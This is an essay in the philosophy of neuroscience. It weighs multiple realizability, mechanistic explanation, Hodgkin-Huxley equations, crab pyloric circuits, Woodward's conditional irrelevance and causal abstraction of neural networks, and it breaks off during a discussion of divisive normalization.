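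In *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, Sober (1999) replies that an explanation with too much detail is still an explanation. It would be wrong to say that the peg fits because it is green, since its colour has no effect on whether it fits. The molecules do have an effect, although most people aren't interested in them.

Sober also uses the example of smoking. Suppose that cigarette smoke always contains one of two harmful ingredients, A1 or A2, and that these give smokers different probabilities of cancer, p1 and p2. The overall probability of cancer for a smoker is then an average, weighted by how common each ingredient is:

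p = p1 × Pr(A1 | smoking) + p2 × Pr(A2 | smoking)

If 60% of smokers inhale ingredient A1, with a 20% risk of cancer, and 40% inhale ingredient A2, with a 5% risk, the risk for smokers as a group is 14%. But no individual smoker has a 14% risk once we know which ingredient they inhaled. "He smoked" and "he inhaled A1" both explain a man's cancer, but the second gives a better idea of how likely the cancer was. It may also help his doctors if the two ingredients cause different tumours.

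Sober therefore thinks that each instance of a higher-level kind still has a lower-level explanation, however many ways the kind can be realized. He treats the choice between a broad explanation and a deep one as a matter of taste. That seems too permissive, because the question being asked usually determines which explanation is needed. Someone comparing cancer rates in smokers and non-smokers needs the average effect of smoking, while an oncologist choosing a treatment needs to know which ingredient caused the cancer.

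Sober allows that a list of physical realizations may fail to describe what they have in common. If someone asks what pineapples and prime numbers share, "each is either a pineapple or a prime number" is a joke rather than an answer. He regards this as a point about description that does not affect explanation. For psychology, though, it is the most valuable part of Fodor's case. A researcher who wants to know why Gresham's law applies to shell beads, banknotes and cheques would learn little from three separate physical accounts unless told that all three are money.

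### Whether brains really differ

Kim and Sober do not dispute the first premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, attacking that premise has more recently become fashionable.

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, Bechtel and Mundale (1997) think the premise looks plausible because philosophers describe minds in less detail than brains. An octopus and a human both count as hungry if hunger is whatever makes an animal look for food. But they look for different foods in different ways, so their hunger also differs when described in more detail. And when brains are described in less detail, many of the differences between species disappear. Bechtel and Mundale expect mental kinds and brain kinds to match much better if both are described at the same level of detail.

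They support this by pointing to how neuroscientists map brains. Early in the twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann divided the human cortex into 47 areas by cell type and layer thickness. He compared 55 species of mammal and used the same numbers for areas that he thought corresponded. Researchers still learn about human vision largely by studying macaques, and brain-imaging researchers average results across many people. If each brain carried out the same functions differently, these methods should work badly.

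In an online discussion, *Brain lesions and multiple realization*, Kenneth Aizawa, one of the main defenders of multiple realization, replies that a function can have a single location without having a single realization. Injuries to the same place may disrupt the same ability in two people even if the cells there work differently in each. Another contributor objected that neuroscientists identify an area such as V1, the first visual area of the cortex, by how its cells are organized as well as by its position. The correction is fair, but Aizawa's point still holds because two areas can share a general organization and differ in many of their cells' properties.

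The idea of matching grains also has a problem. The blog post *What is "the grain problem"?* notes that vision, colour vision and three-colour vision are easy to list in order of increasing fineness, but that it is unclear what the corresponding list for brains would be. Without a common scale, it is hard to say whether a philosopher has described the mind more coarsely than the brain.

Sungsu Kim makes a stronger objection in *Testing Multiple Realizability*. The brain structures that Bechtel and Mundale compare are homologous, meaning the species inherited them from a common ancestor. Humans and macaques would have similar visual areas for that reason alone, even if a very different structure could do the same job. The relevant evidence comes from traits that evolved independently. Polger mentions that humans form memories with the hippocampus, while bees use very different structures called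 mushroom bodies. The worry about grain applies here too, since humans remember things that bees don't need to, such as phone numbers, and "memory" may be a coarse word for two rather different abilities.

### Differences that count

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro have tried to say exactly when a physical difference makes for a second realization. *On Multiple Realization* (2017), on the Blog of the APA, gives an example of a difference that clearly doesn't. If one watch has a slightly longer minute hand than another, nobody would call them two different ways of making a watch.

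Polger and Shapiro's test has four conditions, stated in full in the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *The Multiple Realization Book*. Two types of corkscrew help illustrate them. A waiter's corkscrew has a single lever that rests on the rim of the bottle, while a winged corkscrew has two arms that turn gears.

- One way of classifying things must put the two together, as "corkscrew" does.
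- Another must separate them, as a description of their mechanics does.
- The features that separate them must be among those that make both of them corkscrews. Levers and gears pass this test because they pull the cork, but red and blue handles fail it.
- The difference must be more than ordinary variation within the shared kind, such as one corkscrew pulling a little harder than another.

These conditions are hard to meet in brains. In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur reported on ferrets in which signals from the eyes had gone to the auditory cortex since early in life. The ferrets could see to some extent, and philosophers took this as a striking case of multiple realization. But Polger reports sceptics' objections that the rewired ferrets saw much worse than normal ones and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex.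 According to the British Society for the Philosophy of Science's review of the same book, Polger and Shapiro conclude that the two areas did not work in relevantly different ways and that the remaining differences were ordinary variation.

The ferrets show why good cases of multiple realization are hard to find. If two pieces of tissue perform exactly the same function, they may work in much the same way, and if they work differently, a closer look may show that their functions differ too. This doesn't prove that multiple realization is rare in nature. In *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, Alex Rosenberg replied to Shapiro's earlier work that natural realizers do differ in causally relevant ways. But a list of species with different brains is not enough, because each example needs checking.

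Aizawa has argued that one common form of multiple realization is easy to miss. When two factors jointly produce a result, a change in one can make up for a change in the other. For example, driving a current of 2 amps through 6 ohms takes 12 volts, and so does driving 3 amps through 4 ohms. He calls these compensatory differences and thinks they are everywhere in nature. Neuroscientists have found good examples in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters.

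### Twenty million versions of a small circuit

A small group of neurons in these animals produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of cell fire repeatedly in a fixed order to drive muscles that filter food. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder asked how precisely the properties of the cells and synapses must be set to produce this rhythm. They built a model with one cell of each type and seven synapses. They used five versions of the first cell, five of the second and six of the third. The versions differed in how easily various ion channels let current through the membrane. They also tried five or six strengths for each synapse. This gave 150 combinations of cells and 135,000 combinations of synapse strengths, or 20,250,000 circuits.

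About four million of the circuits, or 20%, fired in roughly the right pattern. Prinz, Bucher and Marder then applied 15 stricter criteria based on recordings from lobsters, such as the length of each cycle and the timing of each cell within it. They found that 452,516 circuits, about 2.2% of the original set, met all 15. Some of these produced almost indistinguishable rhythms with very different cells and synapses.

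Real animals vary as well. In 2006 David Schulz, Jean-Marc Goaillard and Marder measured the same identifiable neuron in different crabs and found that several of its currents varied two- to fourfold. Aizawa's point about location applies here, since even the same cell, with the same location and function, can have currents of quite different sizes in different animals.

Whether these circuits count as multiple realizations depends on how strictly one reads Polger and Shapiro's conditions. The differences between the circuits affect how each one makes its rhythm, unlike the colour of a corkscrew's handle, which doesn't affect how it pulls a cork. But all twenty million models have the same three types of cell and the same wiring diagram, so a sceptic could call them variations on a single design. On either reading, the result supports leaving some details out of the explanation. If hundreds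 of thousands of different settings give the normal rhythm, the exact settings in one crab cannot explain why crabs in general have it. An explanation can instead describe the wiring, the kinds of current involved, and the fact that the currents' strengths compensate for one another.

The settings still matter. Nearly 98% of the circuits failed to meet the criteria, so a modeller who chose the values at random would usually get the wrong rhythm. The circuit shows that nervous systems can tolerate a lot of variation in their parts. But it is much simpler than anything that supports human memory or reasoning, so it doesn't show how much variation human abilities could tolerate.

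Temperature limits the lesson further, because it affects every process in a cell, some more than others. Lamont Tang, Marder and their colleagues warmed the circuits of crabs from 7°C to 23°C and reported in 2010 that the rhythm sped up about fourfold while the relative timing of the cells hardly changed. In 2012 they reported that the circuits lost their rhythm at more extreme temperatures and recovered it when cooled. Above 23°C, the timing of the cells varied more from animal to animal than it had at moderate temperatures, which revealed differences between circuits that had looked interchangeable.

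This is much what Fodor expected of exceptions, which the lower-level science has to explain. It also vindicates part of Kim's worry, because a researcher can't safely assume from one crab that the next one's circuit will cope with heat in the same way. Findings about the normal rhythm do generalize across crabs, despite their hidden differences. But to explain why one crab's rhythm falters at a temperature that another's survives, a biologist would probably have to measure the currents and synapses that an explanation of the normal rhythm could leave out.

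## The demand that models map onto real mechanisms

Prinz, Bucher and Marder built their simulated crab neurons from the type of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 to describe the electrical impulse in the squid's giant nerve fibre. The 1952 equations matched the impulse closely, years before anyone knew how ions got through the membrane. Mechanists use the case to argue that a model can fit a phenomenon very well and still not explain it.

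In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver gave the best-known definition of a mechanism, as entities and activities organized so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. William Bechtel and others word it differently, but Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, finds that they agree in substance. An explanation of what a system does must give a largely true description of its parts, what they do and how they fit together. A formula that gives the right output for every input does not qualify, because it leaves out what happens inside the system.

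Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, points out that two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. He calls a conjecture about parts that could produce a phenomenon a "how-possibly" model and a description of the parts that really do produce it a "how-actually" model, and he holds that only how-actually models explain. A mechanism sketch is a description with gaps, which are often hidden by words like "encode" and "process". For Craver, the distinction matters in practice because someone who knows the mechanism can say what would happen if conditions changed, including conditions under which the usual pattern breaks down.

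### The equation for a nerve impulse

At rest, the inside of a nerve fibre is about 60 to 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. During an impulse the voltage shoots up to about +35 millivolts and then falls back below its resting value. Hodgkin and Huxley knew that sodium ions flowing in cause the rise and that potassium ions flowing out cause the fall. They measured these currents while holding the voltage fixed at various values, and summarized the results in an equation for the total current, I, across the membrane:

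I = C_M dV/dt + G_K n⁴ (V − V_K) + G_Na m³h (V − V_Na) + G_l (V − V_l)

V is the difference between the membrane's voltage and its resting voltage. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which stores charge as a capacitor does. C_M is the membrane's capacitance, and dV/dt is how fast V changes. The other three terms are the currents carried by potassium, by sodium, and by other ions that leak through. G_K, G_Na and G_l are the maximum conductances for these currents, which measure how easily the ions cross when the membrane is most permeable to them. V_K, V_Na and V_l, also measured from rest, are the voltages at which each kind of ion would have no net flow. The farther V is from one of these values, the stronger the force driving that kind of ion across the membrane.

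The remaining letters, n, m and h, stand for numbers between 0 and 1 that change with voltage and time, each according to its own equation. They determine how much of the maximum conductance is available. If n is 0.5, then n⁴ is one sixteenth, and if n is 0.9, it is about two thirds, so the potassium conductance rises slowly at first and then steeply. For sodium, a rise in voltage makes m increase quickly and h decrease more slowly. Their product m³h therefore rises and then falls, which makes the sodium current brief.

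Hodgkin and Huxley used currents they had recorded at fixed voltages to calculate that an impulse should travel along the fibre at 18.8 metres per second, close to the measured speed of 21.2.

They also had a physical picture in mind, in which m might be the chance that any one of three "activation" particles had moved into place in the membrane, and h the chance that a fourth particle was not blocking the way. But they wrote that the equations were only "an empirical description of the time-course of the changes in permeability". They thought equations of a very different form would probably have worked as well. An earlier idea of theirs, that carriers ferry the ions across, had already failed to fit the data. Craver compares the particles to the epicycles in Ptolemy's astronomy, which gave the right positions for the planets but did not correspond to anything in the sky.

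In the 1960s Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong proposed that ions pass through gated protein pores called channels. Hille recalled that at the annual meetings of biophysicists, prominent scientists would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications. Researchers later isolated the proteins, worked out their sequences, recorded from single channels and altered specific parts of them. They found that a channel opens when a positively charged part of the protein moves in response to the voltage. Another part of the sodium channel then plugs the pore.

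An enzyme that cuts away the sodium channel's plug leaves the channel unable to shut itself off in the usual way. A modeller could represent the result afterwards by holding h at 1 in the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, but nobody could have learned from h that there was a plug to cut. But the equations turned out to be closer to the truth than Hodgkin and Huxley had reason to expect, since a potassium channel has four voltage-sensing subunits, which fits the n⁴ term. Craver regards such matches as imperfect and lucky.

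### Whether the equations already explained the impulse

Many philosophers think Craver underrates the 1952 model. Arnon Levy argues in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?* that Hodgkin and Huxley left out molecules deliberately, and that their model explains the behavior of the whole cell as the product of many smaller events. Pence (2017) argues in *Potential Controversies* that the model is causal and in an important sense explanatory, and that Craver and his allies have misread the original work.

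The period just after an impulse supports them. A second stimulus then has trouble producing another impulse. In the equations, this is because h is still low, so little sodium can enter, and n is still high, so potassium keeps flowing out. This account does more than summarize the impulse's shape, and it doesn't require knowing what a gate is made of. Hodgkin and Huxley's disclaimer is also narrower than Craver needs. They said they could not explain the changes in permeability, which leaves open whether those changes explain the impulse.

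Craver concedes that what Hodgkin and Huxley knew about membranes and ions was already a partial explanation, and that their equations carry "considerable explanatory weight" once one adds a circuit diagram and details of how membranes and ion channels work. But researchers found out about the channels only later, and he denies that the mathematics alone is an explanation, or that anyone in 1952 could explain why the conductances change when they do. Marcel Weber thought that the laws of physics explain the impulse in this case. In *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*, Craver replies that deriving an impulse from physical laws is not enough to explain it.

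Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, resolve much of the dispute by distinguishing two kinds of explanation. When Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer and it pops, the gas law, pV = nRT, helps explain the pop because it relates the volume of the gas to the temperature she raised. Siegel and Craver call this an etiological explanation, one that cites earlier causes. Explaining why gases expand when heated requires a description of the molecules, because the gas law only restates in symbols that they do. Siegel and Craver call this a constitutive explanation. By the same reasoning, the Hodgkin–Huxley equations can explain why a particular fibre failed to fire a second time, but not why membranes behave as the equations describe.

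### Finger movements and the mapping requirement

In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) propose the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement. Under this requirement, a model gives a constitutive explanation only if its variables stand for parts, activities or arrangements in the real mechanism, and the mathematical relations among the variables match causal relations among those parts. As Siegel and Craver restate it, a model must reveal some details of the mechanism but need not reveal them all.

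Their main test case is a model of finger movements that Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz published in 1985. If you move both index fingers from side to side in time with a metronome, two patterns are easy to keep up. The fingers can move in and out together, symmetrically, or they can move in parallel like windscreen wipers. As the metronome speeds up, people who started in parallel suddenly switch to the symmetrical pattern. People who started symmetrically don't switch, and slowing down again does not bring the parallel pattern back. In its simplest form, the model is

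dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Here φ is the difference in phase between the fingers, 0° for the symmetrical pattern and 180° for the parallel one, and a and b are positive numbers. The ratio b/a falls as the movement gets faster. Near 0°, a small disturbance dies away at the rate a + 4b, so the symmetrical pattern is always stable. Near 180°, the rate is 4b − a. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the rate is 1 and the fingers recover. If b falls to 0.2, the rate is −0.2, so the disturbance grows and the parallel pattern collapses. The fingers switch to the symmetrical pattern when b/a drops to one quarter. The model also implies that people's fingers should wobble more as they approach the switch, and experiments confirmed this.

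Kaplan and Craver think this model describes the switch very well but does not explain it. The variable φ describes the fingers, and a and b do not stand for anything in the nerves or muscles. A falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it, so the successful predictions that defenders of such models cite do not show that the models explain. Kelso and his colleagues evidently wanted more than this model provided, since they went on to model how finger coordination relates to activity in the cortex.

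The verdict seems right about how a nervous system produces the switch, but it is less convincing about why such switches are so common. In 1990 Richard Schmidt, Claudia Carello and Michael Turvey asked pairs of people to swing their legs in time while watching each other, and found the same sort of switch from alternating to matching movement. No nerve connects one person's leg to the other's, so what the two cases have in common can't be a particular piece of neural wiring, and a description of one person's motor cortex would miss it. Fodor made the same complaint about physical descriptions of money.

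### Psychological models as sketches

Psychologists often explain an ability by dividing it into simpler ones, as Baddeley and Hitch did when they divided memory for digits into storage and rehearsal. Philosophers call this functional analysis. On what Barberis describes as the received view, functional analysis is distinct from mechanistic explanation and autonomous from it. In *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, Piccinini and Craver (2011) reject both claims. They argue that a functional analysis is a mechanism sketch, which leaves out some of the structure and becomes a full mechanistic explanation once that structure is filled in.

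On this view, the phonological loop explains people's trouble with long words only if storage and rehearsal really happen in them. For Craver, the signs that a part is real include that several independent methods can detect it and that researchers can use it to change something else. Rehearsal meets these criteria fairly well, since blocking it removes the advantage of short words. The evidence for the store is weaker, and if Hughes is right that people have no separate store, the loop account is at best a how-possibly model. Defenders of psychology can accept all of this, but they reject the further claim that even a correct account of storage and rehearsal is unfinished until someone adds the neurons.

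*Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* identifies a weak point in Piccinini and Craver's argument that functional analyses are sketches of mechanisms. Piccinini and Craver support this claim with considerations about what functional analyses ought to be, not what they are. A psychologist who never intended to describe structure could accept their ideal for neuroscience but reject it for psychology.

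Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, argues that psychological models often don't match the brain's mechanical organization but can still explain perfectly well. One of his examples is John Hummel and Irving Biederman's 1992 model of how people recognize objects. It represents an object as an arrangement of simple solids such as bricks and cones, and its units fire in step when they respond to features of the same solid. The special links that bring the units into step work infinitely fast, which is physically impossible. Weiskopf thinks the modellers had no clear plan to replace these links with something better. The links were there to isolate what firing in step contributes to recognition.

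Zednik, in *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*, replies that making one factor easy to understand is not the same as explaining the phenomenon. A model with infinitely fast links may reproduce the broad trends, but it is unlikely to get reaction times right, and he expects modellers to replace such devices when they demand more of their models. That is a reasonable forecast for reaction times. But an idealization like this harms an explanation only where the false part affects the answer, so his point doesn't show that the links spoil an explanation of something else, such as why people can recognize a mug from a new angle.

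Lawrence Shapiro's reply relies on a 1960s study of memory by Saul Sternberg, which Rumana (2025) examines at length in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*. People saw a short list of digits and then a test digit, and had to say whether it had been on the list. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to their answer, whether the answer was yes or no. If people checked the list one digit at a time and stopped when they found a match, each extra digit should add only about half as much time to a "yes" answer as to a "no" answer. With a list of six, for example, they would make 3.5 checks on average when the digit was there and six when it wasn't. Sternberg concluded that people check the whole list every time, which would explain why the two kinds of answer slow down equally. Shapiro doesn't think this explanation lacks anything that a description of neurons would supply.

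Sternberg may have been wrong. James Townsend showed in the 1970s that a search that checks all the digits at once, but slows down as digits are added, can produce the same response times. So a functional analysis can be a how-possibly model, as Craver warned, and brain recordings might help decide between the two searches. But even if the recordings supported Sternberg, they would constrain the explanation without becoming part of it, because the explanation would still be that people check the whole list, one digit at a time.

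Rumana defends a narrower version of the sketch argument. Rumana concedes that the argument fails for general types of behaviour and for questions about why people's answers have one property rather than another. But Rumana thinks it holds for a complete account of one person's response on one occasion, because that account must include everything that made any difference to the response, including neurons. This is a sensible repair, but it leaves out most of what psychologists study, since they rarely want a complete account of a single response.

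### Whether more detail is always better

If adding detail improves a sketch, the best explanation would seem to be the one that includes every detail. Mechanists gave critics some grounds for reading them this way. Craver wrote in 2006 that a functional explanation lets us answer fewer questions about what would happen under other conditions than the same explanation with the mechanism added. Kaplan wrote in 2011 that, other things being equal, a more accurate and detailed model explains better. Taken literally, these claims would make the most detailed simulation of a brain the best explanation of whatever the brain does.

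Ross gives a counterexample in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*. Many neurons with different sets of channels begin by firing very slowly and then speed up as the current into them slowly increases. Mathematicians have shown that detailed models of these neurons all reduce to one simple equation near the point where firing begins. Ross argues that this explains why such different cells behave alike, because it shows that their differences don't matter. The explanation therefore has to leave out the channels of any particular cell.

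According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies ever holding that more detail is always better, and he said in 2006 that an ideally complete description would be "utterly unilluminating" to human beings. This is only a partial answer, because it treats leaving out details as a concession to our limited minds. He and Kaplan gave a fuller answer in 2020. They said that an explanation tells us why one thing happened rather than another, and that only details relevant to that contrast count, regardless of who is reading.

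The concentration of sodium outside the fibre and the number of open sodium channels are relevant to why an impulse peaked at +35 millivolts rather than +20. The cell's DNA and the packets of transmitter at the end of the fibre are not, although a complete description of the cell would include both. A bigger question can still require more detail. In a passage that Rumana quotes, Craver and Kaplan describe "working memory" as shorthand for many features, each of which needs explaining. Explaining all of working memory therefore means explaining many contrasts, which requires many details.

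Worth Boone and Gualtiero Piccinini argued in 2016 that a mechanistic explanation of a general phenomenon has to be abstract, because it must pick out the parts, powers and arrangements that produce the phenomenon in all its instances and ignore the rest. On this account, a description of the wiring and types of current that crabs share is a complete mechanistic explanation of why crabs in general have the pyloric rhythm. The account also partly answers Ross's case, since the simple equation could count as a very abstract description of how the cells' currents interact. Whether something so abstract is still a "mechanism" is partly a question of how to use the word.

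Kohár and Krickel (2020), in *Compare and Contrast*, think the appeal to contrasts needs modifying, partly because it could multiply mechanisms. They also point out that it's unclear how a mechanist should determine what is relevant to a contrast. Suppose we ask why a neuron fired rather than staying silent. It might have stayed silent because no signal reached it, because a poison had blocked its sodium channels, or because inhibition from other cells cancelled its input. Each kind of silence makes different details relevant, so a researcher has to choose among them before determining how much biology the answer needs.

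Their other worry is that ever lower levels also contain relevant details. The sodium current stops because part of the channel plugs the pore. The plug fits because of the protein's shape, which depends on its amino acids, which behave as they do because of their atoms. A change at any of these levels could change whether the current stops, so all of them seem relevant to why it stopped rather than continued. Kohár and Krickel believe that mechanists can answer this objection, but restricting an explanation to relevant details does not by itself keep it short.

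Franklin-Hall makes a similar point with three bad explanations of how a neuron releases transmitter when transmitter reaches it from other cells. The first cites a membrane vibration that accompanies the process, which mechanists can reject because the vibration does not cause the release. The second divides the neuron into quarters and reports that each quarter changes the state of the next. The third describes every atom. The second and third describe real parts and real causes, but no textbook would print either. Mechanists say that an explanation should use natural parts at the right level, but Franklin-Hall argues that they have not specified which parts are natural or which level is right. Siegel and Craver still list the choice of level among the open questions. Any answer will need a test for when a lower-level fact makes a difference of its own, and mechanists usually look for one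 in James Woodward's account of causes as things one could change in order to change something else.

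## Telling a relevant detail from an irrelevant one

On Woodward's account, almost everything in a brain is a cause of behaviour, because a drastic enough change to its ion channels, synapses or blood supply would change what the animal does. Woodward therefore adds a test for when an explanation can leave a cause out, in *Explanatory autonomy* (2018).

Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at red targets and at no others. The exact shade of a target is a cause of pecking, because changing it from scarlet to sky blue would stop the pigeon. But as long as the target stays red, changing it from scarlet to crimson makes no difference. Woodward would call the shade conditionally irrelevant to pecking, given that the target is red. More generally, take a high-level variable X, a more detailed variable Y and an explanandum E. Y is conditionally irrelevant to E, given X, if

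- some change to X would change E,
- some change to Y would change E, and
- no change to Y would change E while X keeps the same value.

Woodward's main scientific example is a gas. The positions and speeds of its molecules affect how it behaves, but nearly every combination of them that fits a given temperature, pressure and volume produces the same large-scale behaviour. He also quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who point out that you don't need to model quarks to model a bulldozer.

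Conditional irrelevance is harder to establish than multiple realizability because every arrangement of parts that fits the higher-level description must give the same result, not just some. Most of the simulated crab circuits had the right wiring but produced the wrong rhythm, so the strengths of the currents and synapses still matter even when the wiring is fixed. They would become irrelevant only if someone found another variable, perhaps one describing how the strengths balance, that distinguished the circuits that work from those that don't.

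Woodward treats complete irrelevance as an ideal and allows for details that matter only in rare cases or outside the usual range. He doesn't expect psychology to reach it. Fundamental physics is unlikely to improve a psychological explanation, but he finds it plausible that neurobiological facts often still make a difference once the psychological facts are fixed. When they do, an explanation that includes both kinds of fact will be better than a purely psychological one. The macaques' momentary lapses of memory may be an example, since the loop account has no variable to predict them. *Autonomy generalised* builds on Woodward's test to argue that a science can be partly autonomous, with some lower-level details mattering and others not.

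### Causes described too narrowly or too broadly

Suppose a pigeon pecks at any shade of red but ignores blue, and it pecks at a scarlet target. "The pigeon pecked because the target was scarlet" is true but too narrow, since crimson would have worked as well. "Because the target was coloured" is too broad, since blue is also a colour. "Because the target was red" avoids both faults, and philosophers call a cause described this way proportional to its effect.

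Proportionality is hard to define exactly. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2014) challenged Woodward's earlier definition with a variable that has only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the variable met Woodward's conditions, but it gives no information about whether the pigeon would peck at crimson or green. Woodward accepts the counterexample and now says that, other things being equal, we should prefer the explanation that shows more of what the effect depends on. The variable "red or not red" does better by this standard.

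Franklin-Hall also worried that proportionality would favour absurdly broad causes. If tickling the pigeon or stimulating its cerebellum also makes it peck, then "the target was red, or someone tickled the pigeon, or someone stimulated its cerebellum" covers more of the ways to produce a peck. Woodward replies that these are separate variables because an experimenter can change each without changing the others. A blindfold would stop the pigeon from responding to red but not to tickling, and combining the causes into one would hide this difference. The same reasoning suggests that if an injury can block one route to a behaviour but not another, an explanation of the behaviour should list the routes separately.

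However, proportionality does not always favour the simpler description. A table that lists every shade of every colour and marks each one "peck" or "no peck" describes the pigeon's behaviour just as well as "it pecks at red". Woodward concludes only that the simpler explanation is no worse, whereas Franklin-Hall wanted a reason to think high-level explanations are sometimes better, even for someone who could work everything out from physics.

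Woodward doubts that we can judge such a case, and he thinks an explanation has to show what depends on what. In the mid-1950s Richard Feynman said he didn't understand why superconductivity occurs, although he had helped create the theory that governs the electrons involved. Even if the answer was implicit in that theory, he did not have an explanation. Woodward's modest conclusion is that an explanation does not need a detail if leaving it out makes the explanation no worse. That is enough for deciding how much biology an explanation needs.

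Levy and Bechtel argue in *Abstraction and the organization of mechanisms* that scientists can explain some behaviour by describing only which parts affect which. They can then use tools such as graph theory to work out how anything connected in that way will behave. Suppose A slowly switches on B, and C comes on only when A and B are both active. A brief signal from A ends before B becomes active, so C stays off, while a longer signal turns C on. This arrangement filters out brief signals whether the parts are genes or neurons. But how long a signal has to last depends on how quickly B responds, and explaining that would require describing the chemistry.

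### Causal abstraction

Researchers have developed a mathematical version of these ideas, called causal abstraction, and they often apply it to artificial neural networks because they can record and change every unit in one. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the central condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the detailed system, such as a set of neurons, and H is the functional description. The letter i stands for an intervention on L, and "Run" means letting the system go through its steps. The function τ translates states of L into states of H, and ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The condition is met if we get the same result whether we intervene on L and then translate, or translate the intervention and then carry it out on H.

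*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first works out S = x + y and then adds z. To test this, a researcher records the values in the part of the network that supposedly carries S while the network adds (4, 5, 6), then puts them into the same part while it adds (1, 2, 3). If that part does carry S, the output should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. With whole numbers from 0 to 9 there are 1,000 possible inputs, so a complete test would take a million swaps.

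Now suppose that two units carry S between them, each normally holding half, and that the rest of the network adds both to z. These are the results of several interventions while the network is adding (1, 2, 3):

| Intervention | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum of units | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Set both units to their values for x = 4, y = 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 12 |
| Shift 0.5 from unit 1 to unit 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
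| Silence unit 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Setting both units to 4.5 sets their sum, S, to 9, and the functional description correctly gives an output of 12. When S is 3, shifting activity from one unit to the other changes neither S nor the output, which stays at 6. The split between the units is therefore conditionally irrelevant to the output, given S.

The split does matter if one of the units is damaged. Silencing unit 1 gives 4.5, which can't be predicted from S = 3 alone because the loss depends on how much of S unit 1 was carrying. If the units had been holding 1 and 2, silencing unit 1 would have given 5. In the formal terms, silencing one unit does not translate into setting S to any particular value, because the sum still depends on the other unit. So "it adds x and y, then adds z" explains the healthy network's answers well, but not its errors after damage.

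Geiger, Lu and colleagues point out that a network can contain information that plays no part in producing its output. It is therefore a mistake, though a common one, to train a program to read some quantity from a network's activity and take success as evidence that the network uses it. The swapping method helps researchers avoid this mistake. If we can read z from a group of units, but changing those units never changes the answer, then the units don't explain how the network adds z. The same caution applies to reading information from brain recordings.

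Real networks rarely have two neat units for each quantity. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. An obvious procedure is to check each pair separately and then compare the results. Researchers could not find groups of units that carried the separate results, but they found these results after rotating the axes used to describe the network's activity, so that each new variable was a weighted mixture of many units.

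Allowing such mixtures seems reasonable, but there has to be a limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the translation can be as complicated as we like, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. They also tested this on untrained language models with random settings. The task was to work out who receives something in a sentence, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". With a flexible enough translation, the models matched the proposed algorithm in 100% of the swaps, although they could not do the task.

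Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network matched in this way implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but they deny that this always explains much, because we usually want to know what a system will do in cases we haven't tested. If a child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces does so by judging each pair and comparing the judgments, she should also succeed with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. A contrived translation that fits only the shapes and faces gives us no reason to expect this. They think a translation is more likely to predict new cases if it uses variables that the system itself works with.

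Biology therefore matters even where the finished explanation is purely functional. To show that a translation isn't contrived, a researcher needs some evidence of how neurons combine and respond to one another's signals. That evidence can support the claim that the brain computes S without becoming part of the explanation of why the answer was 12.

### Explanations that seem to need no mechanism

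Chirimuuta thinks some explanations in neuroscience don't describe mechanisms at all, even abstractly. Her main example in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2013) begins with cells in the visual cortex that respond best to a bar at a particular angle. If a cell prefers vertical bars, adding a horizontal bar on top of a vertical one reduces its response. This puzzled researchers, who had thought that the cell simply added up its inputs from an earlier stage of vision, and the horizontal bar should not have changed those. In 1992 David Heeger proposed a formula that accounted for it:

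R_i = E_i / (σ² + Σ_j E_j)

R_i is the response of cell i, and E_i is the drive that cell i gets from its preferred stimulus. Σ_j E_j is the total drive to the cells in the neighbourhood, including cell i. The constant σ² sets how strong a stimulus must be before the response levels off, and prevents division by zero when there is no stimulus. Neuroscientists call the operation divisive normalization because it divides each cell's drive by a total for the group.

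Suppose σ² is 10 and a vertical bar gives our cell a drive of 20 while its neighbours get none. The cell's response is 20/(10 + 20), or about 0.67. Adding a horizontal bar that gives a neighbour a drive of 20 raises the total drive to 40, and our cell's response falls to 20/50, or 0.4, although its own drive has not changed. The formula also predicts that responses level off as drive increases. With the vertical bar alone, doubling a drive of 1 nearly doubles the response, but doubling a drive of 100 raises it only from 0.91 to 0.95. Because all the cells in the group share a denominator, a cell with twice its neighbour's drive always has twice its response, however bright or faint the picture.

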